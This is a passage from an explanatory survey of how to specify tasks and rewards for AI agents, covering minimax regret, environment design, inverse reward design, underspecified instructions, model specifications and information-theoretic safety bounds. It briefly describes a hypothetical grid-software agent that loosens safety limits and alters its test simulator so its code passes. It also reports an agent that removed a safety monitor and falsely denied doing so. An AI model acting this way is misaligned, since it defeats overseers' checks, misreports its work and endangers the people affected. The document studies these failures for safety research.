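Dennis also proves that the policy chosen on the agent-referential reading is consistent with the strategy-referential one if the claim meets the two conditions above and does not "assist suboptimal strategies." A claim does this if one policy is worse than another in both of the worlds the agent would expect under them, but looks better when the agent judges each policy in the world it would expect under that policy. Cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is an example. Dennis therefore prefers the agent-referential reading when all three conditions hold,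 since it avoids the circularity. But "consistent" means only that some suitable belief exists, which didn't help the agent with the engine.

### Could a better prior do the same job?

Dennis argues that a Bayesian designer, who thinks about probabilities and expected utility, may do best to build an agent that is not Bayesian. One reply is that the agent only needs a better prior. This works in the engine example, because an agent that considers all six faults equally likely gives each repair a one-in-six chance of working and pays the mechanic.

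It also works in chess. "The opponent makes a best move in every position" describes the opponent without mentioning the agent's policy. Since chess has no hidden information, the best response to such an opponent is to play perfectly too. But the sentence is short only because the optimizer has to work out the best moves.

These examples illustrate a general result. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when an agent faces a finite number of possible environments for a fixed number of steps, with a known reward function, a minimax-regret policy is also optimal for some worst-case prior. In the bet with the safe action, p = 0.5 is such a prior.

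An agent given this prior may still choose the wrong policy, because several policies can tie. Without the safe action, the worst-case prior is again p = 0.5, and under it both guesses and the coin toss have an expected utility of 5. An agent that has only the prior may therefore always take action 1 and get nothing in world 2, while the coin toss has an expected utility of 5 in either world.

The prior is also hard to find, because doing so means solving a game against an adversary who picks the prior, as Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) point out in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*. For a choice between two slot machines with a discount factor of 0.9, Kleine Buening and colleagues found a worst-case prior that gives very good and very bad machines slightly more weight than a uniform prior would. This prior changed with the discount factor and the number of machines, so a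 designer would be unlikely to guess it. A designer who calculates it has already done much of the optimizer's computation, as with the shortest messages for the grid. So a designer can usually get the same behavior without self-referential claims, but every alternative may require a longer message.

Dennis also gives an example in which no prior leads to the policy he wants. There are five worlds and six policies. One policy scores 75 in every world. Each of the others scores 0 in a different world and 100 in the remaining four. Dennis counts a score of 75 or more as success, so only the first policy always succeeds. But the other five average 80 in every world, so whatever the prior, at least one of them has an expected utility of 80 or more.

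This example works only if the agent cannot randomize. An agent that picks one of the five at random has an expected utility of 80 in every world, and its largest expected regret is 20, compared with 25 for the reliable policy, which always succeeds. Minimax regret would then reject the reliable policy too. If only success matters, the designer can give every success a utility of 1 and every failure 0. An ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior then chooses the reliable policy.

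### Training agents on regret

A designer can train an agent on a worst-case or regret objective using *unsupervised environment design*. The designer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program chooses them during training. Walls placed at random rarely form a real maze, and a program designed to minimize the agent's score can wall off the goal.

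*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that uses regret instead. A second agent also tries each maze, and the program's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. An impossible maze gives a reward of zero, so the program has to build mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet. Dennis proves that if the program and the second agent jointly play their best response and training reaches an equilibrium, the first agent has a minimax-regret policy. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a human-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the score-minimizing program and none for agents trained on random walls.

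The second agent stands in for the best possible policy, which is usually unknown. *TRACED* (2025) describes other stand-ins, such as the agent's highest score so far in the same maze. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects environments by "learnability", favoring those the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered.

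Minimizing worst-case regret can also stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so an optimizer that accepts any policy within 0.001 of the best average may return that policy. But the mouse's regret can be close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The paper proves that if the agent can see the whole maze, a policy within 0.001 of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.001 of the best average, whatever the mix of mazes.

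In the paper's experiments, agents trained on random mazes went for the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. With all the regret-based methods, 1% was enough. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than random training. It estimated regret from the best score so far, and agents rarely reached a high score by chance. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, the same method did well in every game, even when only one training maze in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal.

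With this approach, the designer doesn't have to specify how often the cheese is in the corner. But the set of possible mazes has to include some where it isn't, and the reward has to be correct in those mazes too.

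## Giving tasks to AI agents in ordinary language

The instruction "Take this to Anna before lunch," given to a courier robot, leaves out Anna's surname, her room, the time of lunch and the sender's wish that nobody open the parcel on the way. A colleague could easily fill in all of this, and so could a robot that had access to the staff directory and had learned from enough text how people treat each other's parcels.

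A specification language includes both the sentence and how the optimizer interprets it. When the optimizer is a language model, its interpretation depends on what it learned in training and on the files, earlier messages and tools it has for the task. The sentence can be short because the model already has much of the information it needs, just as 1 bit was enough on the grid, where the optimizer had already stored both routes.

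Nobody can therefore tell whether a request is complete from the request alone. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a query underspecified when it and its context don't determine the intended sequence of actions. By this definition, the instruction about Anna may be complete in an office with one Anna but not in an office with two. The definition is stricter than most designers need, though. When the center of the grid is wet, 34 routes are equally good, so a sentence that leads to any of them is sufficient.

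The same instructions can also have a different effect when the model changes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, updating GPT-4o from one version to the next made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

### Reading a specification as evidence

A literal reader applies a specification everywhere, including in places its author never thought about. A more careful reader can use inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. To infer the true reward r from the written reward r̃, it assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

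P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × the total under r of the behavior that r̃ produces there).

A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) × P(r).

Suppose the designer of the courier robot worked in a building with wet patches but no stairs, and specified a score of −1 for each move and −100 for a wet cell, but nothing for stairs. The robot then moves to a building where it can take six moves over some stairs or ten moves around them. If it interprets the specification literally, it scores the routes −6 and −10 and takes the stairs.

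In the first building, the written reward would have worked equally well whatever the designer thought of stairs, so the lack of a stair penalty is no evidence that stairs are harmless. If the robot initially considered a stair penalty of 0 and one of 50 equally likely, it should still do so. The route over the stairs then has an expected value of 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × (−56) = −31, so the robot goes around. The penalty for wet cells, however, is evidence of what the designer wanted, because it affected the robot's routes in the first building, and a designer who didn't mind wet floors would have had a reason to leave it out.

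The original experiments used a similar case, in which the terrain the designer had not considered was lava. The robot planned cautiously across the rewards that were still plausible and avoided the lava.

The method requires information about which environment the author had in mind and a realistic model of the author's mistakes. Many of the trained designers in the food-and-water study wrote rewards whose best policy was wrong even in the grid they were working with. Assuming that a reward worked well where its author tested it would mean trusting those designers too much.

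### Turning sentences into rewards

A language model can also translate a sentence into a reward function, from which an ordinary learning algorithm then trains the agent. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, do this for instructions about how to carry out a long task. The designer writes the reward for finishing the task once and keeps it. For each new instruction, the language model adds two further rewards:

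- A high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), for starting subtask o in state s after finishing subtask o⁻.
- A low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), for taking action a in state s during subtask o.

For example, someone might tell the courier robot to deliver the mail before the coffee and to go slowly with the coffee. The high-level reward can add a bonus for starting on the coffee right after the mail, and the low-level reward can penalize fast moves during the coffee delivery. A single reward of the form r(s, a) can't express either instruction unless the state includes the robot's current and previous errands. Qian and colleagues prove that the two-level form is strictly more expressive than a single reward, and report that agents trained with it followed people's instructions better while still completing their tasks.

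The previous subtask works as a small memory, like the state of a reward machine. This memory goes back only one step, so "do each errand once" still requires a state that records which errands are finished.

When a language model translates a sentence, it has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves out. It has to choose a number for "slowly" and a limit on how late the robot may be for the sake of a smooth trip, which the instruction about the coffee doesn't specify. But the designer can look at the chosen number and change it before training starts, which is impossible when an agent acts directly on the sentence.

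### Taking details out of a complete task

To measure how well agents fill gaps, researchers can start with a complete task and remove parts of it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a procedure for doing this with long tasks, which may take an agent dozens or hundreds of actions:

1. A language model marks the pieces of information in the task description and sorts them into four kinds: the goal, constraints (such as thresholds and dates), inputs (such as which file to use) and context (such as jargon and business rules).
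2. It writes new versions of the task with one or two pieces missing.
3. Agents try each version several times, and the researchers classify it by the results.

A version is *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and *benign* if the agents reliably succeed anyway. The researchers discard versions that have become different but complete tasks, as when "Find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users."

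The final set has 285 versions of tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. In some runs, the agent could ask questions of a simulated user, played by a language model that had the original task description. The following results are for 100 versions from MCP-Atlas. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

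| Model | Full task | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The three models scored 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that those models had solved. The researchers also chose the mix of versions, making half of them outcome-critical. The fall from 100% to 47% therefore does not estimate how often ordinary requests fail. Most of the benefit of asking questions came from the outcome-critical versions, which Opus 4.5 rarely solved without asking. With questions, its success rate rose from 14% to 70% on those versions, from 73% to 77% on the divergent ones, and from 90% to 100% on the benign ones.

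The kind of detail also made a difference. GPT-5.2 solved the following shares without asking, with the gain from asking in brackets:

| Missing detail | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 48% (+23) | 32% (+11) | 61% (+26) |
| Constraint | 33% (+45) | 47% (+0) | 66% (+26) |
| Input | 35% (+41) | 32% (+0) | 78% (+17) |
| Context | 75% (+8) | none tested | 83% (+17) |

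A missing input did much less harm in code repair than in tool use, probably because an agent can search the code for the right file. Missing context did the least harm, although only about a dozen versions in each benchmark tested it. Missing constraints lowered success in LHAW more than they lowered completion in AM-Bench, probably because an agent in LHAW succeeds only if it passes all the original checks.

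Vague details in a task description can hurt an agent's performance more than missing ones. Pu and colleagues tested office tasks with details either deleted or replaced by vague words. For example, the color #87CEEB for spreadsheet headers could become "a specific shade of blue." Across 233 candidate versions of these tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% when details were deleted and 19.2% when they were made vague. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice a missing detail and ask about it, but tends to make a confident wrong guess about a phrase like "the file."

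### When a question is worth its cost

If an answer would settle the matter, an agent should ask when

chance of a wrong guess × loss from a wrong guess > cost of the question.

Suppose the courier robot is 80% sure which Anna the sender means. If a delivery to the wrong Anna counts as a loss of 10 and a question as a loss of 1, going ahead loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so the robot should ask. If the sender is in a meeting and an interruption counts as a loss of 5, the robot should go ahead. It should also go ahead if a question counts as 1 but the wrong Anna would hand the parcel back, a loss of 3, because the average loss is then 0.6.

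Pu and colleagues tested whether agents respond to a description of the user's time, though they didn't assign a value to that time. They gave Sonnet 4.5 different notes about the user and ran it on MCP-Atlas 300 times with each note. The gain is the increase in the average share of checks it passed.

| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
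| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions gained about 0.13 points each. The agent without a note asked 62 more, which gained about 0.11 each, and the last 80 gained only 0.03 each. This calculation is rough because the agent didn't ask the same questions every time, but it suggests that the agent asked the more useful questions first, and that one sentence about the user's time is a practical way to choose when it stops asking.

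Asking rarely is not always a sign of good judgment. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run and gained less than half as much per question as any other model. But in code repair, it asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier study that also found that follow-up exchanges helped agents fix software issues, but that agents had trouble detecting ambiguity.

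The questions were often poor. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. Real users would probably help less than the simulated one, because it always had the missing detail, while real users sometimes have to work out what they want.

### Which details to state

The LHAW procedure includes a simple score that a designer could use before writing a request. Each detail gets 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much harm a wrong value would do, and 0, 0.5 or 1 for how easily the agent could guess or find the right one. The priority is

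harm × (1 − guessability).

The exact name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 if other people's software will look for that name. The name of an input file scores 0.5 because the agent can list the folder's contents. A universal convention scores 0. The score is only a rough measure of specification value because it treats each detail separately.

People seem to be bad at judging which requirements a model will guess. Yang and colleagues took requirements from prompts that developers had written and tested whether models met them when the prompts left them out. The models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements overall. They met 70.7% of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under some condition, such as warning travelers about the weather. These models are old, and newer ones may guess more. But designers also easily forget rare conditions,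 and trying a few typical examples won't reveal the omission.

A designer can begin with the goal and the criteria for accepting the result, then add exact limits and exceptions. The designer can leave out details that the agent can easily look up. If the designer hasn't decided something yet, it is better to write "ask me about the color" than "use a suitable color."

### Testing two wordings

Shortening a request is safe if the agent still behaves the same way. To test this, a designer can run both wordings in the same situations and compare the final results. Pu and colleagues compare runs by which checks they pass, so two runs can count as equal even if the agent took different steps.

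The test situations have to include ones where the wordings might lead to different results. Testing a travel assistant only on domestic trips won't show whether it needs an instruction about visas. There also have to be enough runs to catch occasional failures. If the shorter wording causes a failure one time in ten, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Because the same wording can lead to different results, the designer should compare the difference between the wordings with the variation between runs of each wording.

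A model's runs can agree with one another even when the task description is incomplete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on incomplete task descriptions. On average, a model's programs for the same task were 2.79 times as inconsistent as with the original descriptions. But for a large fraction of the tasks, the model chose the same reading every time, and often none of 25 attempts matched the intended one. If the task is to remove duplicates from a list, for example, all 25 programs might keep one copy of each number when the user wanted to drop every number that appears more than once. The designer can catch this only by testing a case whose right answer is known, such as 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which should become 1, 3, 4.

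Comparing several models may also reveal a gap that testing a single model would miss. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models over 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their written specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The study recommends using such scenarios to find contradictions and unclear wording in the specifications.

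### How much to write down for every task

Companies that train models also write specifications meant to apply to every conversation. OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec, has rules that users can't override and a larger number of defaults that they can.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the Spec is so detailed, rather than a short instruction like "be helpful and safe." It accepts that intelligence can often replace rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but argues that intelligence doesn't reveal which trade-offs people want. Other rules only made up for the limits of weaker models. For example, the Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. Newer models learn to do this in training, so the advice no longer changes their behavior.

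The revision of October 2026 went further in this direction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions run out. The new version groups its guidance under five values. The first is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, respecting human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style, and that models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. OpenAI kept some stronger defaults. For example, a user can explicitly ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't infer this request from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

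Besides cutting text, OpenAI added several pages on how to use context and expanded its discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of a request, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The revision therefore gives less guidance on what answers should look like and more on how to interpret requests. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings where it can, so it might return both versions of the list without duplicates. If it expects the user to regret something, such as an angry email, it can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made.

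Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in substance, but makes two criticisms relevant to what to leave out. First, the new version dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. Second, many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give no guidance on hard cases. The second criticism seems right, because an example adds information only if readers might otherwise have disagreed about it. OpenAI itself recommended examples near a difficult boundary in its March explanation.

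Relying on judgment is riskier for constraints than for style. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the revision came a week after OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and falsely denied it. The new version keeps firm limits where OpenAI thinks people need protection, but Mowshowitz points out that users can now override the principle on controlling side effects, which used to be a hard rule.

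Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies and found Anthropic's the most compliant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's specification, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each about one clause of the company's Model Spec. In one of them, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model should write one. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures predate the October revision and give every clause equal weight, regardless of its importance.

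Guo and Wolfe used another model as the grader and gave it the complete Spec. The grader was more accurate when it also had a short note on what compliance meant in the specific conversation, even though the Spec should in theory have been enough to judge each answer.

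## How much information a safe specification would take

On the five-by-five grid, a specification needs 1 bit. An agent that runs an electricity company's software has a much larger domain, and nobody can list all the tasks in it. Marklund and colleagues argue that making a fixed reward function for such an agent safe under unlimited optimization would take more information than anyone can supply. They support this with a theorem, so the conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions.

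### A capable agent with an imperfect reward

In this model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as years of a company's software logs. The designer's true reward r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer sends a message about r*, and the agent builds a proxy reward r̂ from it. The agent then learns how its environment works, and finds and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The message needs at least I(r*; r̂) bits, the mutual information between the true and proxy rewards, so the question is how large this must be for the agent's policy to be safe.

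The rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on outcomes. They are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to reward the actions themselves, for example when they match what a person would have done. The designer also writes the message without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two values. The *contemporary value* is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without any information. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value*, or unrelated-goal value, is the best expected reward from pursuing a goal chosen without any information. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function is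 much more dangerous, because it does everything it can to rearrange the world to suit that function. The designer sets a safety threshold V† somewhere between the two values, and anything below it counts as catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so the code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could fix this reward once someone had noticed the problem. Marklund and colleagues accept that any single failure can be ruled out this way, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

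### The bound and its two factors

The theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward reaches the threshold, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q).

- p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could produce it if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.
- q is the unrelated-goal value plus half its standard deviation.
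- D(a ‖ q) = a log₂(a/q) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − q)). This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a coin that lands heads with probability a is from one that does so with probability q.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome has a 0.001 probability of being safe, and the reward is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for an unsafe one. The designer wants a safe outcome at least half the time, so the threshold is 0.5. Each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, as if the outcomes were sorted at random into a million groups and only one group turned out to be attainable.

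The agent will pick the outcome in the attainable group that has the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy's favorite has to be safe in about half of all the groups. Without information, it would be safe in only one group in a thousand. Raising this to one half takes

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

for each group. For a million groups, that makes 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. (In this simple case, the bound holds without the standard deviation, so q is just 0.001.) The divergence is therefore the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and 1/p is roughly the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the others are unattainable.

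The table shows how the total changes with each factor when the threshold is 0.5.

| Attainability | q = 0.001 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4 bits | 9 bits |
| One in a million | 0.5 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Making safe outcomes a thousand times rarer only about doubles the total, because q appears inside a logarithm. Making outcomes a million times less attainable multiplies the total by a million. That would turn half a megabyte, about the length of a novel, into half a terabyte, or about a million novels. A determined designer could write the first but has no hope of writing the second, so whether the specification is feasible to write depends on how attainable the outcomes are.

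Marklund and colleagues do not measure attainability. For the coding agent, they suggest that the designer might need millions or billions of fallback outcomes, each taking terabytes to specify. The terabyte figure is probably too high. Writing out a long log in full takes terabytes, but the theorem concerns only the bits needed to pick out a safe one. If one log in a thousand is safe, the designer and the agent can agree in advance on a numbered list of random logs, and the designer can then identify a safe one with about 10 bits. This would take terabytes only if safe logs were extraordinarily rare.

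### What the bound assumes

The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is clearly false for two logs that differ by one second in one timestamp. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known *cells*. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

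They argue that this kind of generalization hardly helps. If nothing in the environment is random, and all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, then the cell is no more attainable than any single outcome in it, so the bound doesn't change.

But outcomes in a cell often differ in details that the agent does not control. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The probability that at least one is attainable is 0.63, so the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. For the electricity company, an exact log may be attainable only if a particular customer calls at 10:02, while "no blackout this year" may be attainable no matter when the customer calls. The argument depends on there being cells that people care about and that are hard to attain, and Marklund and colleagues give no evidence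 about how common such cells are.

The large numbers also depend on the restriction to describing outcomes, to an agent that will pursue them as hard as it can. A designer who can name policies instead needs 0 bits to reach the safety threshold, because the threshold is never higher than the contemporary value, and some policy achieves that value without any information about the true reward. For the coding agent, "Do nothing" would be enough, since people already run the grid without it.

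In the model, anything the agent has learned about human preferences from books and conversations also counts as part of the message, because the proxy depends on the true reward only through the message. Language models train on many terabytes of text. Most of it contains little information about any one designer's preferences, but nobody has to write it again for each new task. A bound of half a terabyte is therefore not obviously out of reach for a language model, though a billion terabytes would be.

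The limit on message length assumes that all messages are equally long. If the length can vary, the average may be slightly shorter, but for a message of 4 million bits the designer saves at most about 23 bits.

### Gaining from a few bits

The bound applies to an agent that maximizes its proxy without limit. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes less strongly can do better than the contemporary value, no matter how few bits the designer sends. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*.

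The agent starts from P₀, which gives equal probability to all the policies that are best in the absence of information. It then shifts toward policies with a higher expected proxy reward:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(λ × expected proxy reward of π).

The number λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to fully maximizing it. The theorem requires that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. Its proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward at first rises too, at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true reward. A fainter copy carries fewer bits and slows the rise, but the rate stays above zero.

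Suppose there are a million starting policies. About 600,000 are good, with true and proxy rewards both equal to 1, and about 400,000 are useless, with both rewards equal to 0. A single policy exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a proxy reward of 20 but a true reward of −1.

| Optimization pressure λ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.99 |

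A little pressure favors the good policies while the bad one is still too rare to matter. As λ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain disappears, along with most of the original value. The expected proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the proxy gets no warning. The theorem proves that a useful λ exists but gives no way to find it, and the gain may be tiny.

Developers already use methods of this kind. When they train a language model on a reward, they often penalize it for moving too far from the original model, or they stop training early. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimization will start to do harm. The paper relies on earlier mathematical results about the gap between a proxy and the true goal. If extreme values of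 the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, stronger optimization stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest proxy scores come mostly from errors.

Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, since their errors can grow in any direction the proxy leaves open. This claim is less well supported than the mathematics behind it, which covers only particular families of probability distributions. They also say that the relevant distributions are unknowable for a goal nobody can write down. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case more likely than the others.

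### Whose uncertainty the bits measure

Mutual information depends on how uncertain the true reward is to begin with, and designers can be uncertain about their own preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call this *specification uncertainty* in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026). They assume that a designer, given enough time, could write a program that represents their preferences. Before doing that work, the designer doesn't know which program it will be. This differs from *empirical uncertainty*, which is ignorance of how the world works.

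They treat the starting probabilities as the designer's, not the agent's. If the designer chooses the agent's beliefs, those beliefs are part of the design that the theory has to evaluate, so they cannot also be the standard of evaluation.

The November paper also replaces the two reference values. *Baseline value* is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to the designer's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a program. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

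V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In one example, the designer has a favorite cell and a hated cell on a 48-by-48 grid whose opposite edges join. People have already moved things close to the favorite cell and will keep moving them closer if left alone. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 undoes half the benefit and is 0.5-catastrophic.

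Another example is a player who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. If a program fills the world with random blocks, it destroys the city, which is a catastrophe for the player. But the random blocks almost certainly won't form the city the player would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. Marklund and colleagues want to measure this kind of accidental loss because the usual worry about AI is that it will be indifferent to people, as loggers are to the animals in a rainforest.

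The November paper calls the earlier unrelated-goal value problematic because it relies on facts about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do, and those facts are not obvious. The March theorem uses that value in q. The November paper offers new definitions but does not restate the bound in terms of them, so the exact number of bits in the March theorem depends on a value its authors have since given up.

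Their examples also conflict with another assumption of the March theorem, that the range of attainable outcomes is independent of the true reward. On the 48-by-48 grid, the starting cell is typically within ten steps of the favorite cell, while a random cell is 24 steps away on average. An agent that sees where things start can therefore guess roughly what the designer wants without a message. The November paper makes the same point about the real world. People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, and evolution has shaped people to suit their surroundings, so that they want things that are already there, such as the oxygen in the air.

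### Features left out of the reward

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features, and the designer wants more of each. The features compete for limited resources. The proxy reward includes only some of the features, and the agent keeps increasing this reward for as long as it can.

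Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the limited attention of users. Only revenue and quality are in the proxy, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose no feature can fall below zero and the system starts with little revenue and a happy community:

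| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent improves the outcome up to the middle row, then undoes the improvement. The last gains in revenue and quality are small, but they use up everything left for the other two features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that if the agent settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

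This alone need not be a disaster. In the example, utility falls by only 1.9 from start to finish. The loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions: the missing features can fall far enough, and moving too far in any direction eventually leads to an impossible or bad state. The second condition fails if, for example, gaining one unit of revenue always reduces diversity by exactly one unit and the designer values them equally. The agent can then trade one for the other indefinitely without changing their total value.

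The courier robot's designer could leave out the politics of Canada because the robot has no use for them. In this model, every omitted feature takes up resources that the agent could use for something else, so the agent always has a reason to reduce it. So whether an omission is harmless depends on what the agent can affect, and a more capable agent can affect more.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) examines how accurate an alignment method has to be. For three models, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can still get past the method. The conditions depend on both the method's accuracy and the true values, so no single level of accuracy is safe for everything people might want.

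### Whether harm can ever be fully specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes the much stronger claim that no specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. Young's central theorem is that the mutual information between O and I is always less than the entropy of O, so the specification always leaves some uncertainty about which situations are harmful.

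The first step of the proof sketch assumes the gap that the theorem is meant to prove. In that step, harm is said to contain information that the specification lacks, because harm is external to the specification. The second step is that a perfect specification would leave out no such information, so a perfect specification supposedly cannot exist. But a message can fully describe a fact that is external to it. For example, the forbidden cell on the grid is external to the designer's message and has an entropy of 4.52 bits, and a message that names the cell carries all 4.52 bits.

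Young labels several further claims as conjectures, and acknowledges that people could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference. One conjecture is that a system cannot guarantee alignment if a concept like harm has more than one possible meaning. Young argues that because harm has positive entropy, a specification must miss some of it, but positive entropy only means there is something to specify.

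A gap in information need not cause harm either. The 1-bit message on the grid leaves a gap, but the robot still always stays dry.

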